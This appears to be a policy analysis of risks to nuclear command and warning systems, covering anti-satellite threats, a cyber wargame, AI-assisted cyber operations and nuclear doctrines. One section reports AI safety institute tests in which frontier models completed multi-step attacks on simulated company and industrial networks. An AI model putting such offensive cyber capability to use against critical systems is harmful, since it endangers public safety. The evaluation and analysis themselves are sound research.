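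China's satellites face similar threats. In November 2025, a report quoted in The Washington Times (2025) complained that longstanding American policy had limited the development of weapons against satellites. On 14 September 2026, the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged that the United States already had such weapons in orbit, without disclosing how many or what they could do. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a military commentator who accused Washington of exaggerating the Chinese threat to justify its own weapons.

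### What AI adds in orbit

AI has a documented role in surveillance. According to the US Department of Defense, China is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit. The department also says China's growing satellite fleet has greatly improved its ability to follow American forces on the ground and in space. ChinaTechNews' *China Advances Orbital Intelligence with Dual Launches* (2026) describes a university satellite, launched in November 2026, that analyses its pictures and discards useless ones before sending the rest to the ground. This capability would help little in finding an American warning satellite, which stays above the same point on Earth for years.

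There is much less evidence of AI in the attack itself. The Pentagon's section on Chinese weapons against satellites does not mention AI. Software could plan a close approach that uses less fuel or is harder to notice, but satellites can already meet using ordinary orbital mechanics, and China has done this repeatedly. Machine learning might help a jammer more, by recognising and following a signal that keeps changing frequency. Chinese scientists claimed in early 2024 that they could monitor and analyse the whole electromagnetic spectrum in real time, which would be a step towards such jamming, but the Pentagon's account of the claim does not attribute this ability to AI.

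China's space programme is second only to the American one, so its anti-satellite weapons are weak evidence for SIPRI's argument that AI makes nuclear command systems vulnerable to states with modest means. A poorer state could more easily buy or build a ground-based jammer than a spacecraft that can reach geostationary orbit.

### American precision strikes and Chinese fears

Chinese strategists worry that their nuclear missiles, as well as their sensors, might not survive an attack. CSIS cites technical studies finding that accurate American cruise missiles could destroy silos almost as effectively as nuclear warheads. Such a strike would leave China dependent on its mobile launchers, which mature AI tracking software could expose, as the Tsinghua scholars cited by SIPRI feared.

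Cruise missiles also pose the problem that the BrahMos posed for Pakistani officers. Richter and Tom quote a Chinese expert who argued in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk in flight carries a nuclear warhead, and that this might force states to consider using nuclear weapons first. China's warning satellites would struggle to detect cruise missiles, which give off little heat.

The Pentagon's 2025 report assures China in general terms that Washington does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" it. American planners can also promise to strike only the ships, aircraft and conventional missiles attacking Taiwan and leave the nuclear force alone, but that promise is difficult to keep because the DF-26, a missile that can hit aircraft carriers, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China had about 550 DF-26s in 2025, according to American intelligence testimony reported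 in UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*. An American campaign against the missiles that threaten its carriers would destroy nuclear-capable ones too. That could look much like the start of a disarming strike to the Chinese officers who control those missiles.

### How alarming is a lost sensor?

Suppose the two countries are fighting a conventional war and a Chinese warning satellite stops working. Until then, China's leaders thought there was a 1 per cent chance that an American nuclear strike was coming. Assume that the United States would disable the satellite 90 per cent of the time before a nuclear strike, and 10 per cent of the time in a war it meant to keep conventional. Bayes' rule, the same calculation as for a North Korean unit that loses contact with Pyongyang, gives the chance of a nuclear strike as

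0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

In 1,000 such situations, ten would involve a coming nuclear strike, and the satellite would fail in nine of them. It would also fail in 99 of the other 990, so only nine of the 108 failures would precede a nuclear strike.

If conventional attackers disable such satellites half the time, the same calculation gives about 2 per cent. The table shows the result for different values of this frequency and of the leaders' initial estimate. All the numbers are illustrative.

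| Chance that a conventional attacker disables the satellite | Chance of a nuclear strike, if leaders started at 1% | If they started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 10% | 8% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |

The first row roughly describes a satellite that serves only nuclear warning. A conventional attacker would have almost no reason to strike it, so its loss would be very alarming. Attackers have an ordinary military reason to strike a dual-use satellite, and the more often they do so, the less a defender can infer about their intentions from its loss. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would therefore reduce attacks on nuclear sensors but make each one more alarming.

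The calculation covers only misinterpreted warnings. Even leaders confident the attack was conventional might want to act early, because without the satellite they might not detect a nuclear strike until it was too late to fire the silo missiles.

Even a low probability of a strike can justify precautions. If being caught unprepared would be 50 times as bad as dispersing the mobile launchers for nothing, dispersal makes sense whenever the chance of a strike is above 2 per cent. Leaders who put the chance at 8 per cent would disperse the launchers, and American satellites would detect the movement. The same reasoning does not extend to launching missiles, because a mistaken launch would start the nuclear war that the leaders feared.

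Leaders may not reason this way. People often neglect the initial probability and fix on the 90 per cent, which is the chance of losing a satellite if a nuclear strike is coming, not the chance of a strike once a satellite is lost. They may also count related losses as separate evidence. If leaders treated each loss as independent and kept the 10 per cent figure, they would put the chance of a nuclear strike at 45 per cent after two losses and 88 per cent after three. But an attacker who disables one warning satellite for conventional reasons will probably go after the others too, so the second and third losses should add little to the estimate.

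Nobody knows the right probabilities. Ukraine and Iran have shown that attackers hit warning sensors in conventional wars, which should make such losses less alarming, but neither country has nuclear weapons. Chinese officers trained to fear a missed attack might start by putting the chance of one well above 1 per cent, and a war would raise that estimate. They would also have little time to debate it. Defence24 suggests that Xi matters most as the one person who could stop a planned response once it had begun. He could do that only if someone told him in time that the warning might be wrong.

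## A wargame on cyberattacks against nuclear command, and what AI adds

Governments keep their cyber operations secret, and no public case shows how a nuclear-armed state behaves when it learns during a crisis that an enemy has hacked its command network. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame of such a crisis, with 580 players in 115 teams. The game did not involve AI, but it is probably the most direct evidence on how people would use a cyber weapon against nuclear command and how they would react to being vulnerable to one.

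### The Gray Region crisis

Each team played the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, has comparable wealth, armed forces and nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the second, Other State invades Our State, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

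Each team of four to six players divided up roles such as head of state and minister of defence, discussed the crisis, chose from a list of 16 possible actions and wrote a plan. Each player then filled in a survey about the reasons for the team's choices. The two scenarios together took about three hours.

The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. One group had an "exploit", a way into Other State's nuclear command network that would probably work and would stop it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A second group was told of a weakness in its own network that gave Other State the same kind of access. A third group had both the exploit and the weakness, and a control group had neither. The briefings described the exploit and the weakness in nearly identical words, so the wording would not explain it if players trusted the exploit more than they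 feared the weakness.

Schneider and colleagues tested three hypotheses. The first, close to "use it or lose it," predicts that teams with a weakness will fire early, raise their alert level or hand launch authority to lower commanders. The second predicts that the same teams will hold back because uncertainty makes people careful. The third predicts that teams with an exploit will trust it too much and attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

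### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the exploit.

| Briefing | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

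The weakness mostly made players cautious. In teams that had only the weakness, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of the weakness in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for attacking Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four left it out. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, although nothing in their briefing suggested they had it. Many players described the cyberattack as less escalatory than other options because the enemy might not notice it or know who was responsible. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) had expected real governments to be tempted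 for a similar reason, and thought each side would consider cyberattacks on the other's command system early in a crisis.

Mutual vulnerability restrained teams only in the first, milder crisis scenario. There, teams with both the exploit and the weakness used the exploit about half as often as teams with only the exploit. In the second scenario, they used it slightly more often.

The weakness did have one dangerous effect. To make sure they could still retaliate, some teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or planned to automate launch. One team told its commanders to fire nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, an order similar to North Korea's 2022 law. Several teams wanted the enemy to know about such orders, hoping this would deter an attack. A War on the Rocks article about a survey experiment on British parliamentarians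 and the public also argues that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit was a greater danger than fear of a weakness, and that delegation and automation came second. The result supports Kroenig and Massa's doubts about "use it or lose it". It also fits Acton's worry about damage limitation, since players who thought they could disarm the enemy took the greatest risks.

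### How much the game can show

Few teams used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had some 28 teams, so the percentages correspond to about six teams that had only the exploit and three that had both. The chance that all nine would have an exploit by luck is about one in 500, so that result is fairly solid. The difference between six and three could easily be luck, and so could the difference in alert levels in the first scenario, which was about 22 teams with an exploit against 16 without.

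Each team played against a written scenario, not a live opponent, and made one set of decisions per crisis. A team that attacked Other State's command network never learned how Other State interpreted the attack, so the game could not produce the misinterpreted warning that Acton fears. No team had its own network attacked. Teams knew only that an attack was possible, and that it would affect their ability to launch, not their ability to detect missiles.

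The wording of the briefing may also explain some of the restraint. Several players said they held back because they thought their weapons might no longer work. A government whose warning system is failing but whose missiles still work faces a different choice.

Schneider and colleagues made the exploit and the weakness more powerful than they thought likely in reality, because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave in a crisis. Even an extreme weakness did not push teams into firing first, which makes that finding stronger. The finding about the exploit is less secure, because real leaders would probably have a less reliable tool and might trust it less.

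The players were unpaid volunteers, and advertisements for some of the games mentioned new technologies. More than half were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and one session included a former head of state. However, only 16 per cent had nuclear expertise, and 71 per cent were American. The crisis was fictional, though 59 per cent of players said they had a particular country in mind. Most seem to have followed the scenario closely. In an online session, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who were given the same scenario in a survey.

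The choice of method can change the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with a wargame on tailored nuclear weapons, which are designed for limited effects. The survey results suggested that such weapons make escalation more likely, but the trend was weaker in the wargame.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the closest experiment on AI, a set of randomised crisis games from early 2023. The games varied how much players knew about the extent of a rival's AI adoption, but did not vary attacks on nuclear command. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the differences in what they knew had no observable effect on their strategy. European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental games on AI and nuclear decisions. The Hoover Institution has published the materials for the Gray Region game, so other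 researchers could rerun it and tell some teams that AI had found their exploit.

### How cyber operations could affect nuclear command

A cyber intruder could spy on a nuclear command network, interrupt the links that carry warnings and orders, or corrupt the data so that operators see something false.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the damage depends on how the network is built, using percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks fall apart when they lose parts. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them can lose a large number of nodes and still work, while one that depends on a few large hubs can collapse after losing two or three.

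Modern warning networks draw on many kinds of sensor, so a cyberattack on one usually achieves little unless it is the only sensor watching a particular place, as China's Pacific warning satellite may be. But the data flow into a few processing centres, which are much more valuable targets and also serve conventional operations. Command posts are the most dangerous targets because there are so few, but they are also the hardest to reach.

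Schneider considers corrupted data the worst of the three problems. When a link fails, operators at least know something is wrong. False data may go unnoticed, and operators who discover it may stop trusting everything else on their screens.

A defender's use of AI to fuse data can hide which measurements led to a warning, making a small manipulation harder to find. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider warns that the risk of manipulated data grows as surveillance networks come to rely on AI.

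The boundaries of the nuclear system are also unclear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) writes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other military networks feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise. Shanahan, a retired American general, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to build AI directly into its NC3 systems. He worries more about the surrounding networks, because leaders could rely on a conclusion without knowing that AI had shaped it. An enemy could also use AI to forge a recording of a political or military leader during a crisis.

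The record so far is somewhat reassuring, since according to Schneider it suggests that individuals are, if anything, overly cautious when they suspect a nuclear false alarm. But military organisations do not always share that caution, as the Chinese preference for avoiding missed attacks shows.

### What AI can do on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete without human help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially outperformed both trends. AISI calls its set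 of tasks "narrow" and says it is unclear whether a new, faster trend has begun.

AISI also tested the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack step by step. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in three of ten. With so few attempts, the gap between the two models could be due to chance. The improvement over time is much clearer, since the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier, according to AISI in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

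These tests begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, but gaining access is probably the hardest part of attacking nuclear command. The most sensitive links are encrypted, and tapping them often requires getting physically close to a cable or an antenna. Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulty of getting remote access to NC3 and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated".

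The tests are also weak evidence about old equipment. A company network uses commercial software that probably appears often in AI models' training data, whereas an NC3 component from the 1970s may be one of a kind, with secret manuals. A model that does well against the network might do badly against the component. Old equipment can still have serious flaws, but an attacker has to reach and understand the equipment before exploiting them.

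This protection is shrinking. The United States has committed more than $77 billion to replacing its older NC3 equipment with digital systems, according to Schneider and colleagues. In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) argues that the change adds speed and resilience but also introduces cyber vulnerabilities that the analogue systems did not have. As nuclear networks come to resemble ordinary ones, AISI's results will apply to them more closely.

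### Spying or preparing an attack?

States have good reasons to spy on each other's nuclear command. A government that could read its rival's warning network might learn that the rival was not preparing to attack, which would calm a crisis. But an intruder can often use the same access to damage the network later. Lindsay gives both motives for intrusion, intelligence in peacetime and attacks on nuclear forces in war.

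A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may not know how long the intruder has been there, what else it has reached, or whether it aims to spy or sabotage. In peacetime the state would probably treat the intrusion as espionage and remove it. During a war, it would have to consider that the enemy might be about to cut off its launch orders. The danger is greater because the intruder has a reason to use its hidden access soon if it fears losing it, which can happen with the next software update.

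Governments have no settled rules for cyberattacks on nuclear command. The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* describes American cyber forces as constantly operating against rivals, most of them nuclear-armed, while it remains undecided when a cyberattack warrants a non-cyber response. Schneider's review of past cases finds little evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. This is encouraging, but none of the cases involved an intrusion into nuclear command discovered during a major war.

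A June 2025 SIPRI paper gives the example of a state using AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. AI could also make the attacker's intentions harder to read. Shanahan warns that enforcing prohibitions on an AI agent is much harder than directing it towards a task. He is writing about agents inside a state's own nuclear system, but the point applies equally to an agent sent to spy. If a spying agent altered something by mistake, the victim could hardly tell the mistake from sabotage.

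Doubt about the attacker's identity matters most when the attacker has no nuclear weapons. Moscow knew that Ukraine had hit Armavir, and Washington knew that Iran had hit US bases in the Gulf, but the source of a cyber intrusion is not so obvious. If a small state broke into Russia's warning network, Russian officers might well suspect the United States first.

### Could a poorer state do it?

Su and colleagues' claim that AI helps weaker states fits cyber operations better than it fits the missile and drone strikes. Skilled operators are scarce, and AISI's results suggest that AI can now do some of their work. In the Gray Region game, at least 40 per cent of players said they would have done more in cyberspace if the two countries had been unequal, whichever was stronger.

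But an attacker needs more than skill inside a network. As an invented example, suppose a state has a 2 per cent chance of getting into a nuclear command network, a 10 per cent chance of finding its way around once inside, and a 20 per cent chance of then producing the effect it wants at the right moment. Its overall chance of success is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 2,500. If AI raises the middle figure to 60 per cent, the chance becomes about one in 400. A sixfold improvement in the skill that AISI measures can therefore leave the whole operation very unlikely to succeed.

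AI may also improve the other two steps, though AISI's tests on simulated networks do not measure them. Getting in may require a human agent with physical access, as Operation Spiderweb required people in Russia. Controlling the effect requires knowledge of a secret system and preferably a copy to practise on. Large intelligence services are much more likely to have such agents, knowledge and copies than a poor state that has bought access to a good AI model.

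A poorer state has a better chance against the surrounding networks that Shanahan describes, such as conventional military systems that pass data to nuclear ones. Entering such a network would give it less control over nuclear forces, and it might not know that the network had a nuclear role. If attempts cost less, states would also make more of them, and more would fail. The victim would have to guess the purpose of each failed attempt it discovered.

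AI could also change behaviour without making any attack work. The SIPRI paper predicts that the risks of entanglement will grow if either side believes AI has made an attack more effective, and the teams that invented their own exploits show how easily people come to believe this. South Korea is the most obvious example. If its leaders thought a cyberattack could hold back North Korea's launch orders, Kill Chain would look more likely to succeed. But a North Korean missile unit might fire because it had lost contact with Pyongyang.

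## Nuclear doctrines on non-nuclear attack in Russia, the United States, France and Britain

Several governments also try to protect their command systems through declaratory policy, publicly warning that a non-nuclear attack could bring a nuclear reply. A SIPRI paper by Su and colleagues cites the doctrines of four states as responses to non-nuclear threats. North Korea's is the clearest example, because its 2022 law explicitly mentions a non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command. The Russian, American and French texts are less clear examples, as is British policy, which the paper does not cite. Some of their clauses are new, others repeat Cold War positions, and none mentions AI.

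### Russia's conditions in 2020 and 2024

Russia first published its policy on nuclear deterrence in June 2020. CNA, an American research organisation, translated it within days as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020). President Putin approved a replacement on 19 November 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry published the official English text as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Both versions list conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including a ballistic missile attack on Russia or its allies and the use of weapons of mass destruction against them. Their provisions on non-nuclear attacks compare as follows.

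| Situation | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that would disrupt nuclear retaliation | A condition, if it affects critical state or military sites | A condition, in almost the same words |
| Conventional aggression | A condition only if the state's very existence is in jeopardy | A condition if it critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
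| Mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones | Not a condition | A condition, once Russia has reliable data that they have taken off and crossed its border |
| Aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's help | Not mentioned | Counts as a joint attack by both |

Russia's condition on attacks that disrupt nuclear retaliation matters most for command systems. Russia published it in 2020, four years before Ukraine hit the radar at Armavir. It does not specify a weapon, so it would apply equally to missile and drone strikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. The CNA translation refers to sites whose loss "could" disrupt retaliation and the official 2024 text to infrastructure whose loss "would" do so, but this difference probably comes from the translation. Nobody outside the Russian government can tell whether the condition was new in 2020. According to TASS's *Putin approves Nuclear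 Deterrence Policy Framework* (2020), the published document replaced a similar one from ten years earlier that Russia had kept secret.

The condition on conventional aggression changed more. "Critical threat" is a lower bar on paper than the old wording, because a country can lose territory without ceasing to exist, but it is also vague. When Putin signed the decree, Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia also claimed several Ukrainian regions where fighting continued daily. If every loss of claimed territory counted as a critical threat, the condition would already have been met when Russia adopted it.

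In its 2020 version, Russia listed drones only among the military dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter, alongside missile defences, hypersonic weapons and lasers. In the 2024 version, it kept drones on that list, added anti-satellite weapons, and also named drones in the condition on mass launches. Neither version mentions AI.

The rule on joint attacks determines whom Russia would treat as an attacker once a condition for nuclear use was met. Putin announced the idea on 25 September 2024, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reads it as an attempt to dissuade the West from giving Ukraine military help. The timing supports that reading, since Putin signed the new text two days after news broke that President Biden had allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Moscow had warned that such a step would change the nature of the conflict, according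 to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

The radar strikes are less likely to have prompted the revision. Liang and Mutalov (2024) report in *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* that the changes came out of a yearlong study by several ministries. A study that ended in September 2024 would have begun around autumn 2023, more than half a year before the drones reached Armavir. The strikes could still have influenced the outcome, but the condition that covers warning radars hardly changed, which would be odd if the drafters had thought Armavir exposed a gap in it.

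Several smaller edits loosened the text. The 2024 version no longer calls nuclear weapons "exclusively" a means of deterrence, as the 2020 version did. It drops compliance with arms control agreements from the principles of deterrence, and it commits Russia to keeping its forces at a "sufficient" level rather than a minimally sufficient one. A new principle provides for central command over nuclear weapons outside Russian territory. This became a practical matter in May 2026, when Russia moved some warheads to Belarus, according to *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026).

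### Did Armavir and Spiderweb meet the conditions?

When Ukraine hit the Armavir radar in May 2024, the 2020 text was in force, and only its condition on nuclear retaliation could have applied. That condition requires an enemy to act against a critical site whose loss would disrupt Russian retaliation. Ukraine did act against a critical site, but whether losing Armavir would disrupt retaliation depends on how Russia planned to retaliate. Submarines and mobile missiles could still have fired after an attack, and by Postol's figures the loss of the radar shortened warning by two or three minutes in one direction. On that view the condition was not met. But if Russia planned to launch its silo missiles before enemy warheads landed, the warning radars were part of the retaliation, and the condition arguably was met.

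The wording does not require the attack to succeed. Ukraine's drones did little or no damage at Orsk, but an official looking for grounds could have cited that attack as easily as the one at Armavir.

The 2024 text was in force a year later, when the Security Service of Ukraine attacked the bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb.

| Condition or rule | Armavir, May 2024 (2020 text) | Spiderweb, June 2025 (2024 text) |
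|---|---|---|
| Disrupting retaliation | Arguably met, if Russia planned to launch on warning | Weak case, since the confirmed losses were 1 to 1.5 per cent of nuclear delivery vehicles |
| Conventional aggression | Not met | Not met on any ordinary reading of "critical threat" |
| Mass launch | Not yet in the text | Not met, because the drones took off inside Russia |
| Joint attack | Not yet in the text | Open to Moscow, if it counted Western aid as support |

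The mass-launch condition fits Spiderweb poorly. Although the operation sent over a hundred drones against nuclear-capable aircraft, the condition concerns weapons crossing the state border, and Ukraine had smuggled its drones into Russia in pieces by road. The condition fits Ukraine's ordinary raids much better. In March 2025 Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down 337 drones in a single night. The ministry never defined "massive", but a raid of that size would probably qualify.

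The doctrine permits Russia to use nuclear weapons when one of the conditions is met but does not require it, and the president decides whether to do so. Russia also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles, so the ambiguity is partly deliberate.

### The United States: a list, a shorter phrase and no new review

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's public statement of nuclear policy, is the American text closest to the Russian condition on retaliation. It limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States and its allies, and on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an attack and assess it.

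Su and colleagues take the phrase to imply chemical, biological, cyber and large-scale conventional attacks. This is a reasonable guess about the weapons, but the review defined the attacks mainly by their targets, which included command and warning systems. The review therefore supports SIPRI's point more strongly than SIPRI's own summary suggests. Like the Russian condition, the review's definition does not depend on the means of attack, so an AI-guided drone would count the same as a hand-flown one.

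The clause on warning systems conflicts with a long-standing American promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that keep their obligations under it. Taken literally, the promise would protect such a state even if it destroyed an American warning radar. The 2018 review responded to this conflict by reserving a right to adjust the promise as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack spread. Iran probably fell outside the promise when it struck radars in the Gulf in 2026, because the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025. The strikes did not test the clause on warning systems, because those radars were not part of the American nuclear warning network.

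The Biden administration's 2022 review removed both the phrase and the list. It described deterring nuclear attack as the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons, but said they also deter a "narrow range" of other attacks with strategic effects. The administration considered a no-first-use pledge and rejected it because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-scale damage.

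The wording of US declaratory policy that applies in 2026 is less clear than officials suggest. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told a conference in August that there would be no new posture review. According to the transcript, Department of War's *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026), he said that the 2018 review had done excellent work on declaratory policy and that he had no change to announce. Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, both confirmed that the policy would stay the same. But the 2018 and 2022 reviews differ on non-nuclear attacks against command and warning systems. A Washington Times report, summarised by the Greek site Newsbomb (2026), describes the current policy as deterring nuclear attacks,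 with use only in extreme circumstances, which sounds closer to 2022. Colby's remarks point to 2018, and because he holds the office, that review's list of command and warning systems probably still reflects official thinking, though an adversary could not be sure.

The U.S. employment guidance, the mostly secret instructions on which options Strategic Command should plan for, is changing. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) predicts more emphasis on limited options and short-range weapons. It also cites an NBC News report that the guidance will put less weight on damage limitation. The article counts disabling enemy nuclear forces without explosives as part of damage limitation, which would include cyberattacks on an enemy's command system.

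This matters for Acton's damage-limitation window, because if the mission does shrink, so does the pressure to act early. Colby came close to accepting this for China when he said that neither country would be able to "absolutely dominate" the other.

Limited nuclear options could make the threat to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons more credible. Colby worries that if every option is enormous, a president will refuse them all. The same reasoning applies to an attack on a warning satellite, which hardly any president would answer with hundreds of warheads. But neither official tied the new options to attacks on command systems, and they gave little indication whether the weapons would be used first or only in response to a nuclear attack. Correll said the aim was to raise the threshold at which an adversary would consider nuclear use.

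Asked about using nuclear weapons against Iran, President Trump said that nobody should ever be allowed to use one, according to Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. This weakens the U.S. threat of nuclear retaliation. He could change his mind, but an enemy deciding whether to attack an American radar would know what he had said.

### France and Britain

SIPRI's list includes France because of a passage in the French government's 2017 defence review. According to Su and colleagues, the government acknowledged there that incidents in cyberspace and outer space could lead to "potentially crossing the nuclear threshold". The government was warning about how a crisis might escalate, and did not promise nuclear retaliation against hackers or single out France's nuclear command.

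French doctrine is broader and older than that sentence. France reserves nuclear weapons for extreme circumstances of self-defence, when its "vital interests" are under attack, and does not specify the limits of those interests. Its 2013 defence white paper said that the deterrent protects them against any aggression by a state, whatever its origin and form. A cyberattack or drone raid on French nuclear forces could therefore qualify under the existing doctrine. France had also linked nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attack before the 2017 passage. In January 2006 President Jacques Chirac warned that leaders of states that used terrorism against France would risk a response that might not be conventional.

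In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase in France's warheads and a larger role for European partners. He kept the limits of French vital interests vague and kept the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. In October 2022, he had said that a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine would not affect France's fundamental interests, and critics accused him of reducing the ambiguity on which French deterrence rests.

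Britain's policy has become more explicit about new technology. Like the United States, Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that comply with it. In 2015 it reserved the right to review this promise if chemical or biological weapons made that necessary. The Integrated Review of March 2021, a general review of defence and foreign policy, added "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" as a possible reason for reconsidering the promise.

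This cautious clause reserves Britain's right to reconsider a promise but does not threaten to use nuclear weapons, and it covers only technology that does damage comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. Burning out one radar would do far less damage than that. A cyberattack that caused mass deaths might qualify, and AI could conceivably help to produce one, but the review did not specify any technology. The government's Strategic Defence Review, published on 2 June 2025, the day after Spiderweb, promised £15 billion for warheads and recommended exploring a larger British role in NATO's nuclear mission. It announced no change in the conditions for nuclear use.

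The vagueness of the French and British policies fits how the two countries plan to retaliate. Each keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, and neither has land-based missiles that it would have to launch before an attack landed. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. Losing a warning radar would hurt France or Britain much less than Russia or the United States, which both keep silo missiles ready to fire within minutes. Russia and the United States are also the two that have publicly named attacks on command systems or on their ability to retaliate as possible grounds for nuclear use. Four countries are too few to prove much, but this pattern is what one would expect if the clauses reflect the vulnerability of each country's forces more than any particular new weapon.

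### How much of this is new?

During the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a conventional invasion of Western Europe. Under "flexible response", the strategy it adopted in 1967, its forces would begin with conventional defence and then escalate deliberately, starting with a limited number of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have never given up the option of first use. Colby describes the current American work to expand the president's options as "almost downstream of flexible response".

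The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia abandoned the promise in 1993. Its military doctrine of 2000 allowed nuclear use against large-scale conventional aggression in situations critical to national security. The 2010 and 2014 doctrines narrowed this to threats to the state's existence. The phrase "critical threat" in the 2024 doctrine therefore looks like a partial return to the wording of 2000, which was written when Russia's army was weak and AI-guided drones were not yet a concern.

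The joint-attack rule also has older precedents. When the United States, Britain, France and Russia gave security assurances to non-nuclear states in 1995, all four made an exception for a non-nuclear state that attacked them in association or alliance with a nuclear one. The promise Ukraine received in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in return for giving up the Soviet warheads on its territory, had a similar exception. Russia's rule requires only help from a nuclear state, where the earlier texts required an alliance or association, and it also treats the helper as an attacker.

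Nuclear doctrines now cover new targets and technologies. During the Cold War, NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons in response to an invasion by tank armies. In 2018, the United States included attacks on command and warning systems in its list of non-nuclear attacks that could prompt a nuclear response. Russia's 2020 doctrine included attacks on whatever its nuclear retaliation depends on. Britain added emerging technologies in 2021, and Russia included drones in one of its conditions for nuclear use in 2024.

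| State | Does it name attacks on nuclear command, warning or retaliation? | Does a clause on nuclear use name drones? | Does it name AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (2024) | Retaliation | Yes | No |
| United States (2018) | Command and warning | No | No |
| United States (2022) | No | No | No |
| France (2017) | No | No | No |
| Britain (2021) | No | No | No, only "emerging technologies" |

Other official papers do discuss AI. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States jointly committed to keeping humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, and Britain's defence AI strategy of the same year warned of "machine-speed escalation". Su and colleagues note that a House of Lords committee went further in 2023, acknowledging that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. So at least in Britain, politicians have considered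 AI a danger to nuclear forces, but they did so in documents about AI, and the government has not included this danger in its conditions for nuclear use.

The absence of AI from these doctrines is only weak evidence that governments are unconcerned about it, because a clause that covers any attack on a target does not need updating each time a new weapon appears. The doctrines show that nuclear-armed states worry about non-nuclear attack, and in Russia's case about drones, but SIPRI's claim that AI in particular has sharpened the threat has to rest on other evidence.

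### Do the threats protect anything?

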